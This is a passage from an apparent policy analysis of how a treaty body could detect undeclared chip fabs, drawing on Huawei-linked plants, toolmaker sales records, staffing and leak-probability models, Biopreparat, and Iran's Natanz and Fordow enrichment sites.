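| Industry fab database | Location, node, capacity | Partly, by stopping companies from answering |
| Customs data | Value of imported machines by month and country | Its own data, but not the exporters' |
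| Foreign toolmakers' sales records | Buyer, model, delivery address, servicing | No |

Industry databases gather these records and add information from suppliers. The trade association SEMI, for example, sells a list of more than a thousand fabs with their capacities and processes. Such a list helps show which fabs are already accounted for, but it depends on companies having a reason to talk about their plants.

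Other evidence comes from companies' own disclosures. Topco Scientific, a Taiwanese supplier, confirmed to Bloomberg that a local subsidiary had a contract to handle wastewater for PXW, according to Mobile World Live's *Taiwan companies aiding Huawei chip build-up*. Topco said the contract predated the sanctions on PXW and did not break them. Firms that want to sell shares have to disclose important customers and investors, and the compliance-research company Kharon has found that these disclosures reveal Huawei's ties to chip suppliers. SiCarrier, a previously unknown company, chose to give up its low profile and showed 13 types of equipment at a trade fair in March 2025, according to the China research institute MERICS.

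Loan records can also help locate equipment. In November 2026 Reuters used a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment pledged for loans to locate up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, most of them at one Shanghai data centre, according to Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The filings did not show whether the servers held banned chips or how they had entered the country. A fab that leased its machines might appear in the same registry.

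A government determined to hide a fab could close most of these sources. Chinese data companies began cutting foreign customers off from some corporate records in 2022 and 2023, and a secret project could use the exemptions from the start. A large building with no environmental filing might raise suspicion if every neighbour had one, but military sites and other sensitive projects would also lack one. China cannot close the sales records held by foreign companies and governments.

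### Following the machines

Five companies make an estimated 80 to 85 percent of all chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market. These figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, based on sales records that all five companies supplied. A toolmaker knows where it delivered a machine, usually helps to install it, and supplies parts and maintenance for years. Most of the equipment in any new fab should therefore appear in these five companies' records.

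Investigators would have a large volume of legal trade to search, which makes their task difficult. The five companies sold $38 billion of products and services to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Equipping the large plant, a 7-nanometre-class fab for 50,000 wafers a month, would cost very roughly $11 billion, more than a quarter of that year's sales. Equipping the small plant would cost a little over $1 billion, or about 3 percent, and the buyer could spread the purchases over several years.

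Lithography machines would not stand out much either. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs about 35 passes through an immersion scanner, the best kind of deep ultraviolet machine, the small plant would need 175,000 passes a month. One scanner can do roughly 150,000 with normal downtime, so two would be enough. ASML sold dozens of immersion scanners to China in 2024, more than half of all those it sold that year, so two more would only slightly raise the monthly total in Dutch customs statistics.

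Front companies make this harder by hiding the real buyer. Patel and colleagues describe how an unlisted company can order machines for older chips and put them in a building next to a listed fab, or have them delivered to a warehouse and later moved to any fab. Both methods work because the seller checks the buyer's name and stated purpose at the time of sale, but the machine may be used for decades. Fronts can also buy chips. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through companies including the chip designer Sophgo, and by their later count it received more than 2.9 million dies for its AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security put several Sophgo companies on the Entity List in January 2025.

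A front company can hide the real buyer's identity, but a supplier will almost certainly notice when a company that barely existed two years ago starts ordering machines on the scale of an established chipmaker. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn had all become major customers of the toolmakers before the United States barred exports to them, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The House committee also found signs that Lam Research may have moved some sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that served as their substitutes, but it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

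The sales pattern is the most useful clue in this case for a treaty body, because an investigator could look for it without knowing where the fab was. One customer's orders fall after a restriction, a new customer's rise by a similar amount, and the two share an owner or engineers. But the toolmakers' records were private and the sales were legal, so nobody outside the companies and perhaps their governments could examine the records until Congress asked. The committee needed 11 months, and published its findings nearly a year after the United States had restricted the three companies. A treaty that required toolmakers to report every sale would greatly shorten that delay.

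Estimates from outside the companies are much less precise. In 2024 Patel and colleagues put the Huawei network's spending on foreign machines at $7.3 billion for that year, up 27 percent, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. In 2025 they wrote that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of tools. Both statements can be true, but they would lead an outsider to quite different estimates of how many wafers the machines could process. At the rough cost above, $7.3 billion would equip about six small plants if all of it went into 7-nanometre logic, but much of it went to memory and other products.

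China is also learning to make its own chipmaking machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to the House committee. The Elec reported that one of SwaySure's fabs uses only domestic tools from SiCarrier, and Huawei planned to fill much of the third Guanlan plant with Chinese machines. These purchases would not appear in foreign companies' sales records.

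Lithography is still the weak point. The House committee wrote in 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable deep ultraviolet machine. SMIC and Huawei have since been testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that came out of SiCarrier, and the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that it uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. If Chinese machines replace foreign ones, investigators could still track the foreign parts inside them. Patel and colleagues think fewer than 100 components are critical, a manageable number to track, but a lens is much easier to ship unnoticed than a scanner. The separate effort to build an EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory depends more on people.

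A stockpile would be harder to deal with than either, because machines China has already bought could go into a hidden fab years later without any new purchase. A treaty body would have to count them where they are now. The toolmakers' service records would help, since machines that stop getting parts or service visits may have been moved. Patel and colleagues add that advanced tools send operating data back to their makers, although Chinese law limits what American companies can share.

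### What outsiders could establish, and how fast

These fabs were seldom hard to detect. SwaySure, PXW and the others were registered companies with large buildings, and anyone with their addresses could photograph the sites. Only the third Guanlan plant came close to going unnoticed, and the newspaper reported on it about three years after construction began. It went undetected for less time than that, because local people, suppliers and probably intelligence agencies knew earlier.

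Most of the plants were recognisable as fabs because they belonged to chip companies, but the research centres were exceptions. Tsai and Li list 10 research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, some so large that analysts suspect they also produce limited quantities of chips. A research line has the same cleanroom, machines and gas supply as a small fab. At a tenth of the small plant's output, only the number of wafers processed would distinguish research from a treaty violation.

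Attribution took much longer. American officials restricted PXW in the year it first appeared in these reports, but they didn't list SwaySure until 33 months after it was founded. Huawei was still denying the wider network in July 2026, more than four years after SwaySure's founding. The process node is still uncertain at PXW, Pensun, SiEn and DGGMT. Nobody has published a reliable output figure for any of the plants, even though a chip limit would restrict output.

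These delays are a poor guide to how long a deliberately hidden fab would go undetected. The Shenzhen plants had to look like independent companies to buy foreign machines, so they needed names, addresses, bank accounts and staff. A hidden fab would avoid leaving such traces where it could, but it would then have to get its machines some other way. The lists above also include only the plants that somebody found, so any fab that Huawei or the Chinese state had built without leaving a public trace would be missing from them.

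Much of the effort also went into determining whether Huawei controlled a plant, because sanctions depended on it. A chip treaty might not need to establish this, since it could hold China responsible for any undeclared fab on its territory, whoever ran it. Inspectors would have more trouble with the SMIC arrangement, in which a restricted fab and the permitted one next to it share an overhead track. Satellites can photograph the track but can't show which wafers it carries.

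## Skilled workers and human sources

Much of what outsiders know about the Huawei-linked plants came from people who worked in or near them, and a hidden fab would have such people too. Its owner's risk of exposure depends on how many there are, how much each knows, and whether any can safely contact someone abroad.

### Staff, builders and visiting engineers

JASM, TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, has one of the leanest staffing plans. According to Toyota, a shareholder, JASM expects its two fabs to process more than 100,000 wafers a month and create more than 3,400 jobs, or about 34 jobs for every 1,000 monthly wafers. Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* puts the staff of TSMC's first Arizona fab at 2,200, or 110 for every 1,000 monthly wafers if the plant makes the 20,000 a month that TSMC first planned. Some of those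 people were probably preparing later fabs on the same site.

The small plant would employ 170 people at the Japanese ratio and 550 at the Arizona ratio, and the large plant would employ 1,700 and 5,500. The small plant would be near the top of its range, because someone has to look after every type of machine day and night, and it takes at least four people to fill one post for all 168 hours of a week. For the large plant, *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) gives a figure within the range, 3,000 workers for a typical logic fab, but doesn't state that fab's output. Reasonable working figures are therefore 500 workers for the small plant and 3,000 for the large one.

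Scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fabrication workforce, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). Most of the others are technicians and operators without a four-year degree. Construction workers temporarily outnumber all of these employees. JASM's first fab, which is about the size of the large plant, took 20 months and more than 6,000 workers a day to build, according to DIGITIMES. In Arizona, TSMC counted 12,000 construction workers a day, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Insists Taiwanese Workers Will Not Harm U.S. Jobs At Arizona Plant*.

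The toolmakers also send their own engineers to install and repair machines, but they do not publish how many work at each fab. If the average machine cost $5 million and one engineer looked after ten of them, the small plant would need about 20 engineers and the large plant about 200.

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers | 200 | 1,200 |
| Technicians, operators and other staff | 300 | 1,800 |
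| Toolmakers' field engineers | 20 | 200 |
| Builders on site each day | 600 or more | 6,000 |

These figures cover only the processor fab. A hidden memory plant would need more workers, since Hunt assumes 6,000 for a memory fab.

Builders are the largest group but know the least. A bricklayer may believe he is building a medicine factory, but the pipefitter who installs the gas lines will probably guess that it is something else. Karsten and Koslosky write that American projects have reportedly run late because of a shortage of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. Investigators could look for specialist crews that have disappeared from the open market, but a state could train military construction units to do the work.

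Field engineers are among the best potential sources on a fab. They are few, but they know exactly which machines it contains, and foreign engineers go home afterwards. Export controls have reduced the number of foreign engineers in Chinese fabs. After the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC. A fab that used only Chinese machines would get no visits from foreign engineers.

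### Why experienced engineers are scarce

The skills process engineers learn in a working fab are hard to write down. Hunt calls them tacit know-how and considers them a critical advantage of firms such as TSMC and Samsung. In a 2023 American government survey that Karsten and Koslosky cite, chip companies said engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of specialised training.

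New fabs therefore rely on experienced staff from existing ones. About half of the 2,200 staff in Arizona came from Taiwan. In Kumamoto, TSMC and its partner Sony supplied around 600 of the first 1,700, according to TrendForce. At those shares, the small plant would need roughly 200 experienced people and the large one between 1,000 and 1,500.

Skilled workers can be traced through former colleagues, patents, conference papers and online career histories. A sudden stop in their publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

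China, however, has its own chip industry. It could move 200 engineers out of SMIC without anyone crossing a border, and foreign governments might never notice. It could also train newcomers in a declared fab and transfer them later. According to DIGITIMES, JASM hired 527 people in 2025, mostly fresh graduates, so a growing fab can take in hundreds of beginners a year without attracting suspicion.

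### Recruitment cases in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea watch their chip engineers more closely than most countries do, and their court cases show what this monitoring can detect. The best-known Taiwanese case concerns Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher who left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and a court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC. His moves were well known in the industry, but the court could only delay his work for competitors.

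Less well-known recruits are harder to track. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up an office in Taiwan and hire engineers there. That August, prosecutors charged three people over the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets, after TSMC's own monitoring had detected unusual activity.

The South Korean case closest to a hidden fab involved Choi Jin-seok, a former executive of Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix. In 2023 prosecutors charged him with stealing Samsung's cleanroom specifications and factory layout to build a copy in Xi'an, 1.5 kilometres from Samsung's real plant. They said he had hired about 200 people from the two Korean companies, roughly the number of experienced staff the small plant would need. The copy was never built because an investor withdrew. The alleged theft dated from 2018 and 2019, so the case took about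 four years to reach court, even though the project depended on poaching so many people from two of the country's largest companies.

In each of these cases, someone took a rival's files or hired its staff, and the injured company had good reason to complain. If a government staffed a secret fab from its own companies, no company would be injured in this way.

### The Shenzhen laboratory

Foreign recruits were the weak point in China's most secret known chip project. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team led by former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had been running since early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

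The secrecy measures went well beyond ordinary commercial practice. One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside was to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and institutes, and keeps its teams apart so that they do not know one another's work. Many of its chip staff sleep on site during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited use of their phones.

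The aliases hid the engineers' identities from strangers but not from one another, because specialists in a small field have often met before. Recruitment left more traces. China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad in 2019, and Reuters found government policy documents that listed signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light-source technology, now heads a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

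The story became public because two people who knew the project talked to Reuters, and others confirmed parts of it. All spoke anonymously, and the Chinese authorities did not respond, so the account depends on Reuters' judgement of its sources. It appeared within a year of the prototype's completion and more than two years before the government's 2028 target for working chips. A treaty body would welcome that much warning, but it would also want an address, which Reuters did not publish.

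Foreign governments may have known more. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting employees of Western high-tech companies, but Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes one China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track its former employees, and the project favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired.

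### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed them while openly making vaccines and medicines. Estimates usually put its workforce at 30,000 to 40,000, and many employees knew only the cover story.

One warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Satellite photographs of several sites in the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't show what the sites were for, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much the same equipment. Display factories and chip fabs also have much of their equipment in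 common.

Proof came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989, when the organisation had been operating for about 16 years. He described a programme far larger than Western agencies had believed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account.

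The purpose of a fab is harder to hide from its staff than that of a bioweapons lab. A technician growing bacteria for a weapon may believe they are for a vaccine, but anyone who works in a fab's cleanroom for a month will realise that it makes chips. However, a fab worker may not know whether the government has declared the plant. If a treaty body published the list of declared fabs, any worker who saw it could check.

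### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a secret escapes. His aim was to show that supposed plots such as a faked Moon landing would have come to light long ago. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any one year, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

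The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one leaks. The formula uses that chance as a constant yearly rate of leaks, and the exponential gives the probability of no leak in t years.

The large plant's staff, plus the builders, suppliers and officials who would have to know its purpose, come to roughly 5,000 people. If each person's chance of leaking the secret in a given year, p, is 4 in a million, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is about 98 percent. The yearly leak rate is then 0.0198, and the chance of a leak within five years is L = 1 − exp(−0.099), or 9.4 percent.

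Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N). The lowest value, 4.09 in a million, comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the American National Security Agency (NSA), with the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as N and six years as t. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same value. The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high.

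Biopreparat is a useful fourth case because it belonged to a closed state. Grimes's method, applied to its 30,000 people over 16 years, gives a leak probability of about 1.5 in a million per person per year.

| Source of p | p, per person per year | 500 people, 5 years | 5,000 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1.5 in a million | 0.4% | 4% |
| PRISM | 4.09 in a million | 1% | 10% |
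| FBI forensics | 245 in a million | 44% | 97% |

The estimates for the small plant range from 0.4 to 44 percent, which is too wide to plan around. But the number of people matters a great deal in the table. At the two lower values of p, a plant with a tenth of the people has about a tenth of the risk.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, explains why Grimes's values of p are so weak. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He also counted whole institutions, although far fewer people knew the secret, and this makes p too low. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their work in medical journals.

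His most important objection is to the assumption that a single leak is enough. Before Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance with leaked documents in 2013, a telephone technician and two NSA employees had already revealed parts of it, with little effect. An engineer who told a newspaper about a hidden fab, without a photograph or an address, might be just as easy to ignore.

The mathematics also drew complaints. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader called the chosen values "completely unsupportable". Grimes corrected the equations for groups whose size changes over time, but the version for groups of constant size, which is used here, remains valid. He used the same value of p in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

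### Leaks and recruited sources

The model covers insiders who expose a secret, deliberately or by accident, but not outsiders who go looking for one. An intelligence agency can pick the few people who know most, learn which of them has debts, a grievance or a child studying abroad, and approach them over several years. Its success depends more on effort and access than on the size of the workforce. If an agency had a 5 percent chance each year of recruiting someone inside a plant, it would have a 23 percent chance over five years, more than twice the PRISM estimate for 5,000 people.

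An intelligence agency can also ask a recruited source for the factory's location, the number of scanners or a sample chip, then check the answers against satellite images. Unlike a newspaper, the agency will keep the information to itself to protect the source, and a treaty body may hear nothing until the agency's government chooses to share it. That government may have political reasons to speak or stay silent, as may exiled opposition groups such as the one that publicised Iran's plant at Natanz.

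Sources also invent things. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile germ-weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States cited them in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. An accusation about a fab should be easier to test because a fab stays in one place.

### How secrecy measures change the odds

Travel bans remove skilled workers' easiest opportunity to tell outsiders about a secret program. The Soviet bioweapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected during a foreign trip, and his colleague Ken Alibek left only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A state can take away its engineers' passports, but outsiders may notice if well-known engineers stop appearing at conferences.

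Dividing staff into compartments reduces N, the number of people with something to tell. If only 50 of the small plant's 500 staff knew that the fab was undeclared, the highest estimate in the table would fall from 44 to 6 percent. But compartments slow the search for the cause of a low yield, because engineers find it by comparing results from many steps. An owner who wants good chips soon will be tempted to remove the compartments.

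Closed towns go further by isolating workers' families as well as the workers. The Soviet Union housed much of its nuclear weapons workforce in towns that were left off ordinary maps and that outsiders needed a permit to enter. Such towns are easy to see from above, and a large plant might need housing for 10,000 workers and family members. The small plant could house its 500 staff in a dormitory, much as Huawei already does during the working week.

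All three measures would probably push p below the PRISM value, towards Biopreparat's or lower. They would also make the plant a worse place to work, and intelligence agencies look for resentful employees.

### Rewards, interviews and staff lists

A treaty could make it safer to report violations. Scher and Thiergart propose that governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and set up reporting channels that can withstand heavy state surveillance. They also propose that inspectors interview project staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. They rate both ideas as highly feasible within a year, since neither needs new technology.

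That rating seems too optimistic for a closed state. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists abroad and to take their families along, but no interviews abroad took place before the invasion. A scientist who accepted would have left parents, cousins and colleagues within the government's reach. The offer works better for people already abroad, such as field engineers, students and retired staff.

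Rewards for informants might help. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the larger fines it collects. A treaty body could offer $10 million for the location of an undeclared fab, about 1 percent of what the small plant's machines would cost. If the reward made each person ten times as likely to talk, the small plant's five-year risk at the PRISM value would rise from 1 to 10 percent. The reward would also attract false reports, which would take up inspectors' time.

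Staff lists would help detect a secret fab even if its engineers never talked about it. Each government would declare everyone with experience of running an advanced production line and where they now work, and inspectors would interview a random sample. Suppose that China had 5,000 engineers with 7-nanometre production experience and that a tenth of them changed jobs each year. Inspectors who saw only the totals could not pick out 200 engineers leaving for a hidden fab from the 500 ordinary moves. If they could ask where each person had gone, the fab's owner would need to invent 200 jobs that stood up to checking, each with an office, colleagues and plausible work.

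Governments would have good reason to refuse to give inspectors a list of chip engineers, because foreign spies and rival companies could use it to find people to approach. Inspectors could hold the names in coded form and decode only those drawn for interview. The list would still miss anyone the government had left off from the start, including graduates who went straight from university to the hidden plant. Those graduates would have no experienced engineers to learn from unless the owner also took some off the list.

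## Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow

Iran has twice built a uranium enrichment plant without telling inspectors, first at Natanz and later at Fordow. Both times, other governments found out before the plant had enriched any uranium. Iran dug two huge pits in open desert for the Natanz plant. Fordow, which it built in tunnels that its military had already cut into a mountain, stayed secret longer.

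### Why centrifuge plants are small

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs 3 to 5 percent, according to NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry that gas to the next machine. Each machine raises the share very little, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades. The rotors spin in a vacuum on bearings with almost no friction, so the motors need little power once the machines are up to speed.

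Gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method, needed huge compressors to force the gas through porous barriers. Kemp (2014), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. He says a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

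*Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* describes a plant of 1,000 centrifuges that uses 200 kilowatts and covers 500 square metres, and concludes that such a plant would be very hard to find in satellite images. The power estimates in the table are based on the same ratio of 200 watts per centrifuge. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, measured the Natanz halls from satellite images, and Iran Watch gives the floor space that Fordow's centrifuges need. The depths come from The Algemeiner's *Tunnel Complex at Natanz Nuclear Facility in Iran 'Deeper Than Expected'* (2022) and from the CNN reporters Cotovio and Lendon, in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*.

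| | Natanz, main plant | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Planned centrifuges | More than 50,000 | About 3,000 |
| Floor space for centrifuges | About 64,000 m², in two halls | About 3,000 m² |
| Estimated power draw | 10 MW | 0.6 MW |
| Depth | About 8 metres | 80 to 90 metres |

The actual loads may have been higher, because Iran's first centrifuges were an old design and cooling and ventilation also use power. But even at a full megawatt, Fordow would draw about a fourteenth as much power as the small fab.

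A plant this size could still enrich enough uranium for bombs. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 10,000 units a year would be enough for three weapons. Centrifuges of the type Iran copied produce 1 to 3 units a year each, so 3,000 of them would produce 3,000 to 9,000 units, enough for one to three weapons, though American officials estimated about one.

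### Natanz and the question of who found it

According to most accounts, Iran began digging at Natanz, in the desert south-east of Kashan, around 2000 or 2001. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference and named Natanz as a secret nuclear site. Many people still credit the group with the discovery, including John Negroponte, a former American director of national intelligence. Lewis (2007) objects to this in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*.

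Lewis had argued in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the United States discovered the site earlier. His main evidence is an article by Mark Hibbs in the trade publication *NuclearFuel* in December 2002. Western officials told Hibbs that for about a year American analysts had been growing more confident that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, based on reconnaissance images and information about what Iran was buying. In mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates, and the agency assigned a few staff to study commercial images of the site.

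Some of the other testimony is weaker because it comes from officials with reputations to defend. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to say American intelligence had been surprised, and unnamed officials told *Newsweek* much the same in 2005. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had no such motive. He confirmed to the Associated Press in December 2002 that his agency had received the information roughly six months earlier. Lewis also cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that the United States had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

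The opposition group also got the plant's purpose wrong, according to Lewis. It described a site for producing nuclear fuel, a mistake that somebody passing on a leak might make. Lewis thinks the leak came from the American briefing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. Nobody has proved either version, but the American claim to have been first is sound. Iran's purchases, and perhaps Tinner, revealed the programme, and reconnaissance images revealed the site.

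Unlike the private briefing, the press conference nevertheless gave ElBaradei a news report he could quote to Iran without exposing an American source. He had known the coordinates for months when, in September 2002, he asked Iran's vice president whether the country was building a large underground plant at Natanz, "as reported in the media in August 2002", in the words of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

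The opposition group also gave outside researchers a place to look. Albright and Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used what they called the group's crude geographical information to search a commercial satellite company's archive. They found an image taken on 16 September 2002. The Institute published it that December, and Hinderstein said on CNN that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant, which nobody had said publicly before. The same month the State Department gave details of a "clandestine" plant there, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections* (2003).

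The first satellite image showed two halls still uncovered in the ground, each about 190 metres by 170, with very thick walls and a road running down to them. By a second image in February 2003, the roof of a smaller service building nearly covered its interior, and cranes and trucks were at work on the roofs of the two halls. The dates suggest that the inside of a buried plant is visible only briefly. Lewis points out that the American briefing reached the IAEA at the best time to buy incriminating pictures.

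Albright and Hinderstein allowed one square metre per centrifuge and estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000. Iran had given the IAEA a figure of over 50,000 three weeks earlier. The measurement was useful because press reports at the time gave a figure of 5,000, though Albright and Hinderstein may already have heard some of what Iran had told the inspectors.

### The inspections of 2003

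ElBaradei was due to visit in October 2002 but did not go until 21 February 2003, six months after the press conference. Iran then declared two plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and the large underground one. The Arms Control Association (2003) reported that the pilot plant already held more than 100 centrifuges and that ElBaradei found the site more advanced than his agency had realised.

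At the time of the press conference, Iran was ten months from its planned first tests in the pilot plant and more than two years from moving centrifuges into the large one. The large plant started enriching uranium in February 2007. Natanz had stayed secret from the public for one to two years, and American intelligence had probably suspected it within about a year of the first digging.

Iran had not clearly broken the rules by keeping quiet. Its arrangements with the IAEA required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived yet. Since 1992 the agency had offered a stricter version that required states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build one. Iran accepted it during ElBaradei's visit. A chip treaty that required governments to declare a fab only when it started production would also let them keep it secret during the years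 of construction.

Inspectors had more trouble with Iran's smaller sites than with the large one. Iran had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, and it insisted that it had never used uranium there. It at first refused to let inspectors take samples. The samples they eventually took contained enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. Even daily satellite images of the workshop might have shown nothing unusual during those tests.

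In March 2003, Albright and Hinderstein correctly warned that a country able to equip a plant the size of Natanz could also make several thousand centrifuges for a second, secret plant.

### Fordow's tunnels

The second plant is about 20 kilometres north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellites had photographed the site repeatedly when only a few intelligence services were paying attention to it. After the plant became public knowledge, Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security assembled the archived images into a sequence. He published most of the sequence in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan 2009) and added an image from June 2006 two weeks later.

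| Date of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| June 2004, March 2005, January 2006 | Two covered entrances and a heap of excavated earth, with little change |
| June 2006 | No new construction |
| June 2007 | Building materials by the entrances, possibly a cement store |
| January 2009 | Heavy excavation |
| September 2009 | Work continuing, with the entrances and the new excavation covered |

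Brannan concluded that the Fordow tunnels began as an ordinary military site, one of many in Iran, and that the country's atomic energy organisation took them over later. There was no enrichment project for satellites to detect until mid-2006, so an analyst who looked at the site in 2005 and dismissed it would have been right.

Iran told the IAEA that it had received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 for a "contingency" plant, in case Natanz was attacked, and had started building then. The June 2007 image contradicts this, though only by weeks or months. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials also argued that nobody had designed the tunnels for enrichment, because they had had to change the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit them. This is a fair argument about the tunnels, but it doesn't show when Iran decided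 to put centrifuges in them.

That decision mattered because in March 2007 Iran had announced that it would stop following the stricter reporting rule it had accepted in 2003. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) placed the start of construction within a one-year window that includes March 2007. The IAEA judged from its own set of commercial images that work resumed in 2006, and some governments told it that design work had begun that year. The agency held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own, so in its view Iran had broken the rule whichever date was right.

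### How Fordow came to light

American officials told reporters on 25 September 2009 that their intelligence services had gone looking for a plant like Fordow. They reasoned that because inspectors were watching Natanz, Iran would need a second plant if it wanted material for weapons, and the obvious choice was another secret underground one. "And not surprisingly, we found one," an official says in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), but the officials would not say how they found it.

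The United States had watched the site for several years, but American officials reached high confidence about what was in its tunnels only in 2009, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*. A sceptical article by the news agency Inter Press Service, carried by Common Dreams (2009), reported that the Americans had kept the base under constant surveillance because of its tunnels, as they did many others, yet their secret 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran contained no evidence of a second enrichment plant.

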